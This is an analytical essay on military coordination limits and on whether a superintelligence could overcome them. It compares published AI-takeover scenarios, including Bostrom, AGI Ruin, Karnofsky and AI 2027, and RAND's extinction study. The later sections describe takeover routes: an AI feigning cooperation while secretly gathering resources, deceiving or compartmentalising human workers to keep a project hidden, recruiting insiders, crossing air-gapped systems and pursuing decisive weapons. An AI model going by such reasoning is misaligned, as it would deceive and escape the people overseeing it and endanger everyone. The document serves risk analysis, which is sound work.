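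Horowitz classes nuclear weapons as expensive but organisationally easy, which would make them a rare case of a weapon that needs little integration. American experience after 1945 suggests they need more than this implies. The United States had built the bomb, but a failed practice raid on Dayton showed that its bomber crews still had to learn how to find a city. Suicide bombing, by contrast, is cheap but demands a great deal from an organisation. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which already had methods that worked for them, never adopted it, while the newer al-Qaeda did.

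A student journal's *Book Review* objects that Horowitz never clearly defines organisational capacity, so researchers might infer it from the success it is meant to explain. He does propose indirect measures, including spending on experiments and the organisation's age, counted from the country's last defeat in a major war or change of regime. Researchers can observe these in advance, but his critics in an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF argue that, at least for terrorist groups, size is a better sign of rigidity than age.

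### Eight barriers in the American military

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, applies this kind of reasoning to American adoption of AI, using autonomous drones as the main example. He identifies eight barriers to adoption and judges which would ease in a total war against an equal opponent.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models that run on small devices do about 30% worse than their laboratory versions | Would partly ease |
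| Culture | The Army treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Would ease after early setbacks |
| Bureaucracy | A plan for thousands of drones in two years produced hundreds | Would ease quickly |
| Politics | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an ageing drone | Would be among the first to ease |
| Industry | One manufacturer says avoiding Chinese components makes them 100 times more expensive | Hardest parts would remain |
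| Testing | A drone helicopter first flew in 2013 but was not ready for operations until 2019 | Would speed up, but not disappear |
| Integration | A warship captain put off an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis in 2024 | Would stay difficult |
| Human oversight | Permission to fire took up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Would remain for now |

The cultural example shows how an organisation can learn the wrong lesson from a success. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache helicopters with drones, and a commander reported that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the aircraft worked alone. The Army later tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an older drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. But officers had little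 to gain from reporting failure, and Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the programme, which lasted until 2025.

American strikes on Iran in 2026 show that speeding up a single step can help very little. By one official's account, image-recognition software raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding the language model Claude raised it to 5,000. But American forces struck just over 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Something else, such as aircraft, bombs, approvals or a shortage of worthwhile targets, probably limited the number of strikes. Steckler judges that the faster strikes did not bring strategic success.

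The LUCAS programme moved much faster. A small company won a contract in the summer of 2025 to build this cheap attack drone, copied from Iran's Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat within a year. That fits Horowitz's theory, since a drone that flies into a fixed target requires much less change in how an army fights than one that has to work alongside infantry.

### Four kinds of limit

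The remedy for these failures depends on which of four kinds of limit caused them. Organisational limits come from the skill, incentives, trust or communication of an army's members. Physical limits come from production, transport, energy or distance. Informational limits come from facts nobody on that side knows and events nobody could predict. Adversarial limits come from an enemy who hides, deceives, adapts or refuses to give in.

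Only organisational limits are strictly coordination limits. One way to recognise them is that the failure would disappear if the army's members were skilled, shared a goal and passed on everything they knew, even with the same equipment, knowledge and enemy.

| Failure | Main kind of limit |
|---|---|
| The Royal Navy used early carriers mainly to help battleships | Organisational |
| Iraqi observation posts at 73 Easting sent no warning | Organisational |
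| Armies in 1918 lacked the transport to exploit a breakthrough | Physical |
| The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 | Physical |
| Fog hid the German attackers in March 1918 | Informational |
| North Vietnam kept fighting after losing battles | Adversarial |

Many cases involve more than one kind of limit. The American war planners of 1946 did not know how few atomic bombs they had, but other people in their government did. Their ignorance was therefore organisational, although the shortage was physical. At Liaoyang neither commander could see the whole battlefield, which was an informational limit, but the Japanese army coped with it much better, so the Russian defeat was largely organisational. In Operation Anaconda, American sensors missed al-Qaeda fighters who were hiding from them, so that failure was both informational and adversarial.

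Germany's shortage of skilled pilots in 1944 came largely from lack of fuel and combat losses, so even a perfectly cooperative air force would have suffered from it. The shortage is easy to mistake for an organisational failure because skill depends on organisation.

Steckler's barriers also span these categories. Culture, bureaucracy and politics are mainly organisational, and industry is mainly physical. The technical problems include heavy batteries, a shortage of training data and enemies who use decoys and jamming, so they are physical, informational and adversarial. Armies have to test a new weapon to learn how it will behave, but Ukraine cut drone approval, which had taken one to two years, to as little as two weeks. This suggests that much of the delay was organisational. Ukraine could do this partly because its drones were cheap enough to abandon if they failed.

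Human oversight is different because governments partly want the delay it causes. A commander who checks a target before approving a strike slows the attack, but may also prevent civilian deaths. Removing that check would make the army faster, but not necessarily better at achieving what its government wants.

Coup-proofing is also an organisational problem, but training and better radios would not solve it, because they would make officers more capable, which is what the ruler fears. The problem would disappear only if he could be sure that his subordinates would never turn against him.

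## Which of these limits a superintelligence could remove

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that copies of one program that share a goal would avoid many of the conflicts that weaken human organisations. If he is right, an AI whose officers were copies of itself would have less to fear from them than a human ruler does from his, and it could avoid much of what makes armies fight badly. Copying would do much less about the physical, informational and adversarial limits, which have other causes.

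### What copying would change

An army has to train each pilot separately, but copying a program also copies its skills. Heavy losses would not reduce a unit's experience as they do in a human army, because replacement machines could run the latest version of a program with combat experience from the first day. Bostrom adds that copies could pool what they learn at regular intervals, so a lesson from one battle could reach every unit within hours.

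Copies could also fill the levels of command. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers. The copies all work from one plan, and none pursues a private interest at the company's expense. Kuropatkin's subordinates at Liaoyang had to wait for him to decide, but copies of a general could decide on the spot, much as the general would.

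The argument depends on the copies wanting the same outcome, such as victory for their side. Identical copies that each want to be in command have conflicting goals, and one of them might well attempt a coup. Copies also change as they learn, so goals that match at the start may diverge. An AI that relied on its copies would need a way to detect this.

### How well AI agents work together

The largest success so far is in mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, solved a famous problem about fluid flow in 88 hours. No human organisation could recruit, train and organise 10,000 mathematicians in that time. The work used 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes. With only one message for every 48,000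 tokens, the agents evidently did most of their work separately.

OpenAI's staff still did some of the coordinating. They divided the agents into groups and gave the groups different versions of the problem. After nearly 100 agents had solved an easier related problem, the staff moved agents over from other work. They also used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the company's mathematicians as directing the agents.

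A proof also suits this way of working because a computer can check it. Thousands of agents can fail as long as one succeeds, and the failed attempts use up only computing time, but a general cannot launch thousands of attacks and discard the ones that fail.

Controlled experiments on teams of AI agents give mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and test, with similar computing budgets. Teams and single agents scored about the same on average, but the results varied widely between tests. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than one agent, because separate agents could study the news, company filings and business operations at the same time. On a planning test in Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to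 70% lower than one agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and make the object in three steps, while the teams split those steps between agents and used up their computing budget on messages.

Some military tasks, such as searching a hundred villages, divide easily among many agents. Others have to happen in order. In a river crossing, for example, troops must secure the far bank before engineers can finish the bridge.

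Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb that teams help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it does better. By that rule, a superintelligence that rarely failed would gain little from working in teams. But Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found that the rule failed for customer service. Their three-agent team scored 28 percentage points lower than one agent on average, and it did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted a gain. A design fault may explain part of the gap, since the planning agent never saw the tools' specifications. The rule also rests on a statistical relationship that disappeared under a stricter test, so it is a poor basis for predictions about superintelligence.

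*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of Bostrom's argument. The researchers gave two copies of the same model half the information each, let them exchange messages, and compared their score with that of a single copy that had all the information. The two copies had the same training and the same goal, yet the weakest of the 11 models lost about half their score. Some copies invented facts, failed to ask for information they lacked, or accepted a partner's answer without checking it. Better instructions recovered a substantial part of the loss.

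Shared goals are therefore not enough for good teamwork. But more capable models lost less, which suggests that a superintelligence might lose very little. This extrapolation is uncertain because even the best models in the study lost something, and *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that larger models did not reliably coordinate better.

Similar failures occur in programming. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each added a feature to the same piece of software. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of cases, about half the rate of a single agent that added both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, didn't do what they had said they would, and misjudged what their partners were doing.

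Some of these limits come from how people have organised the agents. If every agent reads every other agent's messages, 10 agents have 90 one-way channels and 10,000 have about 100 million. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, replaced these channels with a shared store, where agents publish their results and search for what they need. Results that others have built on rank higher, and each search returns a limited number of messages, however large the group is.

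In one test, agents looked for contradictions planted in a large collection of documents. One agent running Claude-5-Sonnet found 10.6% of them, and eight agents with the shared store found 57.5%. Performance kept improving as the group grew to 128 agents. Losing an agent did little harm beyond making the group smaller. As at Liaoyang, how the group was organised made a large difference even when its members were equally good.

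Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the one OpenAI used in September 2026. They show that AI agents have organisational limits of their own. But designers have reduced some of these limits within about a year, while armies have taken decades to fix comparable faults.

### When copies lose contact

Two copies of one commander on opposite sides of a hill see different things, so they may make different decisions, even though they would make the same ones if they had the same information. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Copies can keep these pictures alike by communicating constantly, but an enemy with jammers will try to prevent this.

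A unit that cannot reach a shared store gains nothing from it. In the nearest experimental comparison, Kim and colleagues estimated that agents working without contact amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times when a central agent checked their work. These figures measure extra work in the agents' computing records. By a simpler measure, teams made 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as a single agent, so the effect on results was probably much smaller.

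Jamming could also cut weapons off from the superintelligence directing them. The superintelligence may need a data centre to run on, which a small drone cannot carry. A drone without an optical fibre would have to fall back on a simpler program whenever jamming cut its link, and Steckler found that models for small devices already do worse than their laboratory versions.

Copies are also likely to make the same mistakes. If 100 human officers each have an independent 10% chance of falling for a decoy, about ten will be fooled. If 100 copies of one program see the same decoy, there may be a 10% chance that it fools all of them. The average number of mistakes is the same, but an army that relies on the copies could lose everything at once.

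The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects a military AI to have blind spots that a determined enemy could find, especially when an army first uses it (*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025). A superintelligence could reduce this danger by making its copies think differently from one another, but it would lose some of the uniformity that made copying attractive.

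### Factories, materials and time

Even a perfectly coordinated army needs weapons. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could dominate the others. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best humans at every kind of intellectual work. They describe a view on which military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has advanced more slowly than other kinds of AI, so in the short term AGI might not be able to manufacture those weapons fast enough.

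Weisiger similarly concludes that modern armies have so much firepower that no machine would survive for long, so the supply of replacements would limit even an army directed by AGI. Better tactics could partly offset this limit. By the formula used earlier for air forces, a superintelligence that halved the monthly loss rate could support a force twice as large with the same factories, though it would still need those factories to replace its losses.

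One reply is that AI could design new weapons much faster. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) notes that AI identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken older methods about 160 years at their rate of about 2,500 a year. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than a conventional simulation.

Their own examples also show why faster design is not enough. The United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Suppose a weapon needs four years of design and six of building and testing. Even if an AI finished the design instantly, the weapon would still take six years. To finish it in one year, the AI would also have to build and test it six times faster. Cheap drones are easier to develop quickly, as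 Ukraine's rapid design changes show.

A stronger reply is that AI could automate the factories as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as the usual argument for expecting AGI to bring domination, in which automated labour leads to economic and technological superiority, which leads to military superiority. How long this would take depends on how quickly automated industry could expand. American output of combat aircraft tripled between 1942 and 1944, doubling about every 15 months. At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take almost 13 years. If robots could double their output every month by building more robots and factories, it would take ten months.

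Nobody knows how short the doubling time could be, and existing factories would have to build the first robots. Rivals would probably notice the expansion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that states facing domination would have strong reasons to steal the AI model, sabotage its data centres or attack them with missiles. A slow build-up would give them time to do so.

An AI could also pay people to do physical work, or deceive them about its purpose. It could then use existing laboratories, factories and delivery companies without waiting for robots. But relying on human workers would bring back the problems of skill, incentives and trust that copying had removed. Workers could also expose a secret project. If each one independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the chance of exposure would be about 5% with 50 workers and about 63% with 1,000. The AI could lower the risk by giving each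 person a harmless-looking part of the job, though many industrial orders for unusual equipment might still attract attention. A weapon that needs a small laboratory is therefore much easier to keep secret than one that needs an industry.

### Facts that were never observed

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available data to fill in missing information. Judgment means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. They argue that when prediction becomes easier, good data and judgment become more valuable, just as a fall in the price of bread increases the demand for butter. They also use this division to forecast where machines will do well.

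| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Machines do well, as in logistics and administration | Automation is risky, as in choosing targets |
| Difficult judgment | People and machines work together, as in intelligence and planning | People do better, as in strategy and command |

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that AI will make people more important in war. Their argument about judgment applies poorly to a superintelligence, because they were writing about predictive machine learning and explicitly excluded machines that match the human mind. A superintelligence with its own goals would not need a person to tell it what mattered, but one that served a government would still need guidance whenever the government's aims were unclear.

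Their point about data applies to any mind. Suppose a commander wants to know whether the enemy's reserve is hiding in a northern wood (*N*) or a southern one (*S*). By Bayes' rule, the evidence changes the odds like this:

new odds of N against S = old odds × (chance of this evidence if N ÷ chance of this evidence if S)

If the photographs and radio intercepts would look the same in either case, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A more intelligent commander would do the same calculation and learn no more from them.

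But almost everything leaves some trace. Fuel deliveries, damaged crops and soldiers' telephone calls might each point weakly to the northern wood rather than the southern one. Ten independent clues that each multiplied the odds by 1.3 would turn even odds into about 14 to 1, and human analysts might overlook all ten. A superintelligence would therefore recover many facts that people treat as unknowable. It could also send out sensors or spies to look for more, though this takes time and equipment.

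An enemy who knows about this can plant false clues. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary "will attempt to change the problem." They expect opponents of AI-equipped armies to poison the data and adopt tactics that the machines have not encountered.

Some facts also do not exist until the enemy creates them. Suppose a defender can guard only one of two river crossings and tosses a coin each night to choose. Whichever crossing the attacker picks will be guarded half the time, and no amount of intelligence can predict the toss. Weisiger uses this kind of reasoning to argue that even a perfect intelligence would often lose against a competent enemy. He adds that Germany's victory over France in 1940 came from a gamble that could have failed if Allied commanders had recognised the plan sooner.

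But randomness protects the defender only while the attacker's other options are limited, and a superintelligence could find more options. With enough boats it could cross at a third place, or it could bribe a guard to tell it the result of the toss. It could also avoid gambles if it could not recover from losing them.

### An enemy who adapts or refuses to give in

Weisiger thinks counter-innovation would limit any new weapon AGI produced. Ukraine and Russia answered drones with jammers and nets, and any technology that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's most important target. Defenders could use AI too, and he expects it to make well-supplied defences even harder to attack. AI would help most against armies already unprepared for modern war.

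How much countermeasures protect a defender depends on the size of the attacker's lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that an AI fifteen steps ahead of its rivals might have a decisive advantage even if an AI one step ahead might not. If a superintelligence could foresee the likely countermeasures, it could prepare answers to them before the first attack. The defender would also need time to respond. Ukraine's and Russia's adaptations took weeks or months, so they are weak evidence about an attack that is over in a day.

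Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle. Weisiger argues that no rational government would try to destroy an enemy's whole arsenal in a surprise attack, because nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find and easier to launch than to stop, and a single successful retaliation could cause intolerable harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also oppose racing to AGI, are less confident. They warn that AI could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and could help disable the systems that command them.

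Deterrence also assumes that the attacker has something to lose. Generous and colleagues warn that an AI outside human control might be impossible to deter. Losing one city would not threaten a program with copies in many countries as it would a government. But the program would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, and a large nuclear war could cut off all three. Until it had its own industry, it would have a strong reason to avoid such a war.

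Cyberattacks might let an AI disable an enemy without fighting. Weisiger accepts that this is where AGI could most plausibly outperform people, but he says it would have no reliable way to reach critical systems kept separate from outside networks. This underestimates the help people could give. An employee can defeat that separation by carrying in an infected memory stick, knowingly or not. Even so, an attacker would need such a person at many sites to leave a whole country defenceless.

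Weisiger also doubts that complete military superiority would bring the victor the political result it wanted. Military weakness was not the reason the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq. He argues that no message, however persuasive, will make soldiers or citizens act against their core interests. People might resist even harder if they suspected that an AI had written the enemy's propaganda.

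Generous and colleagues take persuasion more seriously. They cite a controversial study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, far more often than people did. Changing an opinion is much easier than getting someone to betray a government, but even at that rate, persuasion would be more useful for recruiting one traitor than for getting a country's leaders to agree to surrender. If an AI has an independent 15% chance of persuading each person it approaches, it will persuade at least one of 20 employees to open a door about 96% of the time. It will persuade all six members of a war council to surrender about once in 88,000 attempts.

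Whether the victor needs that consent depends on its aims. An occupying government usually wants people to work, pay taxes and obey the police. An AI that still depended on human workers would need much the same. Once it had machines to do that work, it could take what it wanted without governing anyone. If it also did not care whether people survived, their resistance would matter only as a physical threat. The difficulties in Afghanistan and Iraq are weak evidence about such an AI.

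### Better integration and weapons that bypass it

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single authority at the highest level of decision-making. Zweibelson (2023), in *The Singleton Paradox*, applies the idea to war and quotes Bostrom's description of an agency that can solve all major global coordination problems. *Superintelligence 8*, a post from the reading group mentioned earlier, explains that a singleton is internally coordinated and has no opponents. Copying the AI might provide the internal coordination, but the AI would still have to defeat or win over its opponents. The post also reports an objection by computer scientist Ernest Davis, who criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

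A superintelligence without coordination limits would be very good at integrated war. Copies that learned at once and shared a goal could bring weapons, skill and supply together much sooner than a human army could, and combine them with persuasion, cyberattacks and human allies.

Better coordination would not by itself let a superintelligence win with one weapon. Armies need integrated systems partly because no weapon works well without fuel, targets and trained crews. An AI that coordinates better could supply these more efficiently, but the weapon would still need them. Even if the German air force had cooperated perfectly in 1944, the Me 262 would still have lacked durable engines.

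A single weapon could be enough to win a war only if it avoided the limits set by physics, incomplete information and the enemy's responses. A better army still faces these limits but copes with them more efficiently.

| Limit | What better integration could do | What a single decisive weapon would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Raise output and reduce losses | Need little material, or make more of itself from what it finds |
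| Informational | Combine weak clues and direct the search for more | Reach its targets without anyone knowing where they are |
| Adversarial | Prepare for countermeasures, divide enemies and recruit allies | Work before anyone can adapt or retaliate, and make the enemy's consent unnecessary |

The atomic bomb of 1945 met almost none of these conditions, since it depended on huge factories, a captured base and the Japanese government's decision to surrender. A weapon that spread by itself would come closer to meeting those on materials and targeting. It would still have to work before people could isolate themselves or find a defence, and leave the AI with the electricity and machinery it needed to survive.

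Whether such a weapon is possible depends on physics, chemistry, biology and the enemy's defences, so evidence about teams of AI agents cannot settle the question. If one is possible, ten thousand agents might invent it quickly. Poor teamwork would not rule it out, since a weapon that needed no army would need very little coordination to use.

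## Single weapons and long campaigns in accounts of AI takeover

Most well-known accounts of AI takeover include a weapon that nobody can resist, but they differ in how much has to happen before the AI can use it. In a single-weapon scenario, the AI wins almost entirely through one new technology. In a campaign scenario, it combines many means over time, such as money, human allies, cyberattacks and factories, and may not need a new weapon.

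Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) sets out the basic account of AI takeover. *AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the starkest version. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), published on his blog Cold Takes, argues that AIs no smarter than people could defeat them by outnumbering them. *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a forecast written as a story. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents the argument to general readers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes people losing control without any attack.

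| Account | What does the decisive work | What comes first, and who builds it | How long it takes | What defenders do | What keeps the AI running afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | In the main version, a weapon prepared in secret | People build an AI that improves itself; it then acquires money, computers and helpers | Secret preparation of unstated length, then a sudden strike | Notice too late | Its own automated industry |
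| *AGI Ruin* | Tiny machines that copy themselves | Existing firms do one small job; the machines build the rest | Unstated, but everyone dies at once | Nothing, for lack of time | The same machines |
| Karnofsky | Numbers and resources | People build most of the AIs; the AIs and their human allies build protected bases | A long spread through the economy, then open conflict | Could shut down servers early, but later hesitate to attack | Servers, factories and robots at the bases |
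| *AI 2027* | Human trust, then a robot economy, with a weapon at the end | Companies and governments build what the AIs design | About three years after AI takes over AI research | Two governments press on for fear of each other | The robot economy |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superior technology, late in the story | Human helpers, then robots that replace workers | Not fixed | Fight the effects without finding the cause | Human society at first, then its own machines |
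| *Gradual Disempowerment* | The replacement of people in work, government and culture | Companies and governments, for their own reasons | Gradual, with no set date | Lose the influence they would need to object | The ordinary economy |

### What happens before the strike

People often cite Bostrom for the image of a hidden weapon that strikes everywhere at once. In his book, this strike comes in the last of four phases. First, people build an AI that can help improve itself. It then overtakes its makers and becomes superintelligent. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be cooperative while it acquires money, computing power and people to act for it. It attacks only when it no longer needs to hide.

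Bostrom also lists six abilities that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money. *Superintelligence 8* explains that he calls one of these a "superpower" only if the AI's ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. Inventing technology is only one of the six, and Bostrom doubts that an AI could be superb at it without wider skills. The AI might also need to work out how a design would behave in practice, fix unexpected faults and obtain materials. This is a strong reason not to read him as saying that an AI could conquer the world just by being brilliant at designing weapons.

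He mentions routes that need no new weapon, such as hijacking politics or manipulating financial markets, but thinks they may be unnecessarily slow. They may also be easier to stop, because people who see an AI winning under the existing rules have a reason to change them. One reader in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion imagined an AI that traded so well that it came to own much of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets before that happened and make people trade in person.

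*AGI Ruin* describes a much shorter build-up. Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world could gain overwhelming power without depending on human infrastructure. In his example, people do a small job for the AI without knowing what it is for. Their work produces a primitive machine that builds better ones, which multiply until they can kill everyone "within the same second". He presents this as a lower bound, since a real superintelligence might find something better.

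This scenario depends more on a single weapon than the other five do, but the weapon would also have to serve as an industry, because the AI would have to maintain itself once people were gone. Self-copying machines would supply their own production and transport. If such machines were impossible or took decades to develop, the AI would need human workers and factories for much longer, and the takeover would become a long campaign.

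New machines also usually need testing. Yudkowsky answers that a much more intelligent mind would learn from less evidence. He points out that, mathematically, one bit of information can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Finding the right design among a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 yes-or-no results, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Twenty tests are enough only if the right design is among the million and every test halves the remaining candidates.

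Yudkowsky notes that critics used to doubt that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they have been quieter since Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made great progress. AlphaFold 2 is good evidence that computation can replace many experiments. However, it learned from protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and nobody has similar measurements for machines that do not yet exist.

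Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the writers most closely associated with sudden extinction, tell a longer story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are concerned with AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, and they say they do not know how many more advances it would take for AI to threaten extinction. The AI in their story depends on human society from the start and for a large part of the story. It gathers money and helpers, and a pandemic then makes people rely more heavily on AI and robots. It develops the technology that finishes humanity off only later.

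Some writers who describe an AI takeover offer the story as an illustration and argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the route. Anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. This is a fair reply to a critic who thinks that refuting one scenario refutes them all. But chess programs have won thousands of games under fixed rules, with equal pieces on both sides. An AI would begin without an army or a factory, and even the best chess program loses to a competent player if it starts with too few pieces. The comparison therefore doesn't show what resources an AI would need at the start to win.

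### Winning through numbers, trust or replacement

Karnofsky drops the assumption of superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do roughly whatever a person working remotely at a computer can do, and compares the cost of creating it with the cost of running it:

copies that can run for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

Using estimates for an AI built around 2036, he calculates that several hundred million copies could run. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. The estimates are very uncertain, but even if each copy needed ten times as much computing power as he assumes, there would still be tens of millions of them, more than the number of soldiers in any army.

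These AIs would have no bodies, and at first people could switch off the data centres that ran them. Karnofsky therefore expects them to behave well until they have secured property with servers, factories and human allies. Governments might then hesitate to attack them, as they do with many small countries today. The AIs would use these bases to make money, recruit people and build robots, as well as to research weapons. Of the six accounts, this one most resembles an ordinary war, with an integrated military system on the AIs' side.

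Karnofsky expects some warning signs before an AI takeover, but points out that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. He also considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single one could dominate. He replies that this balance would not help if the AIs sided with one another against people.

That reply depends heavily on the AIs' willingness to cooperate. Copies of one program might share a goal, but rival companies' AIs are not copies of one another, and people would be using some of them for defence. Karnofsky openly assumes cooperation because he wants to know whether AIs could win if they tried. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, which examines his argument, finds it somewhat dramatic. Its summary shows that the argument also needs human-level AI by 2036, quick adoption across many jobs,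 enough spare servers, sites safe from interference and a failure of human oversight.

In *AI 2027*, people do much of this work willingly. In one of its two endings, an American company sees signs that its AI is untrustworthy but carries on because China is close behind. The AI wins the government's confidence, and both countries build robot factories and armies under AI direction. By 2030 the robots can run the economy, and the AI kills the human population with a biological weapon. Later revisions to the forecast dates affect when such a sequence might begin more than what it would involve.

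In that ending, the weapon that gets the attention comes last, after the AI has secured everything it needs to survive without people. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said governments might go along with this because whoever first built a robot economy run by superintelligence would gain enormous economic and military advantages, which would put them under very strong pressure to build one. He expects AI takeover by default, but gives humanity a 25–30% chance of a better future, which would involve international agreements and ways to verify them.

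In *Gradual Disempowerment*, humans lose influence without an attack. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and governments come to rely on AI for revenue, administration and defence. Citizens who are no longer needed as workers, taxpayers or soldiers have less power to make demands. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* contrasts this slow route with the quick takeovers in *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and suggests that humanity could go extinct either way.

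This account avoids almost every military difficulty because it involves no enemy to beat and no secret to keep. But it requires competition to keep pushing in the same direction for a long time. Governments could tax or ban some uses of AI, and voters would have years to ask for this. The best answer to this objection is that each step would also weaken the voters. Evidence about weapons does little to settle whether laws or dependence on AI would grow faster, which is a political question.

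### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tested the hypothesis against nuclear war, disease and climate change.

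*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report, found that nuclear war would not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI could fire all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. Disease is a plausible extinction threat, but a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, though much stronger greenhouse gases, produced on an industrial scale, could make the Earth uninhabitable.

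Vermeer's team concludes that an AI would find it very hard to cause human extinction, but does not rule it out. In its view, a plan would fail unless the AI had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to win human help and stay hidden, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. The team began by studying individual threats, but the weapon is only one part of its final list of requirements.

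The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that a superintelligence need not limit itself to three methods that people have already studied. It also argued that RAND had used the wrong standard, because conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million, after which the Netherlands surrendered.

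The general point is right, but the percentage is misleading. By the time of the bombing, the German army had been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and had reached Rotterdam, and its commanders were threatening to bomb Utrecht too. The bombing, which killed 1,150 people, was the final push in an invasion by a large army. An AI that wanted a country to surrender after one attack would need an equally convincing way to follow it up.

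One reader defended RAND's approach, noting that the team had deliberately limited its study to extinction, and asked the critics for a concrete strategy that it had missed. The reader also thought RAND was probably wrong about how much further robots would have to develop before an AI could use them in an attack. The Observatory's side replied that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to kill people, and could force some of them to do the killing. If so, extinction could come long after the AI had won, and RAND's findings would be little help in judging how hard it was to win. The findings are still useful evidence against the idea that an AI could accomplish everything with a single use of one familiar weapon.

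Critics who demand a concrete strategy for AI takeover can pick apart any detailed plan, but they cannot test a vague appeal to superior intelligence. Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details of his scenarios because the real ones are unknowable. That is reasonable, but it means his scenarios cannot show how likely a takeover is.

### The odds of a plan with many steps

Suppose that a takeover needs five steps and the AI has an 80% chance of completing each. The numbers are invented. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is

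0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, or 33%

A plan can therefore be more likely to fail than to succeed even though every step would probably work. But the AI may have more than one plan. With three independent routes of this kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70, or 70%

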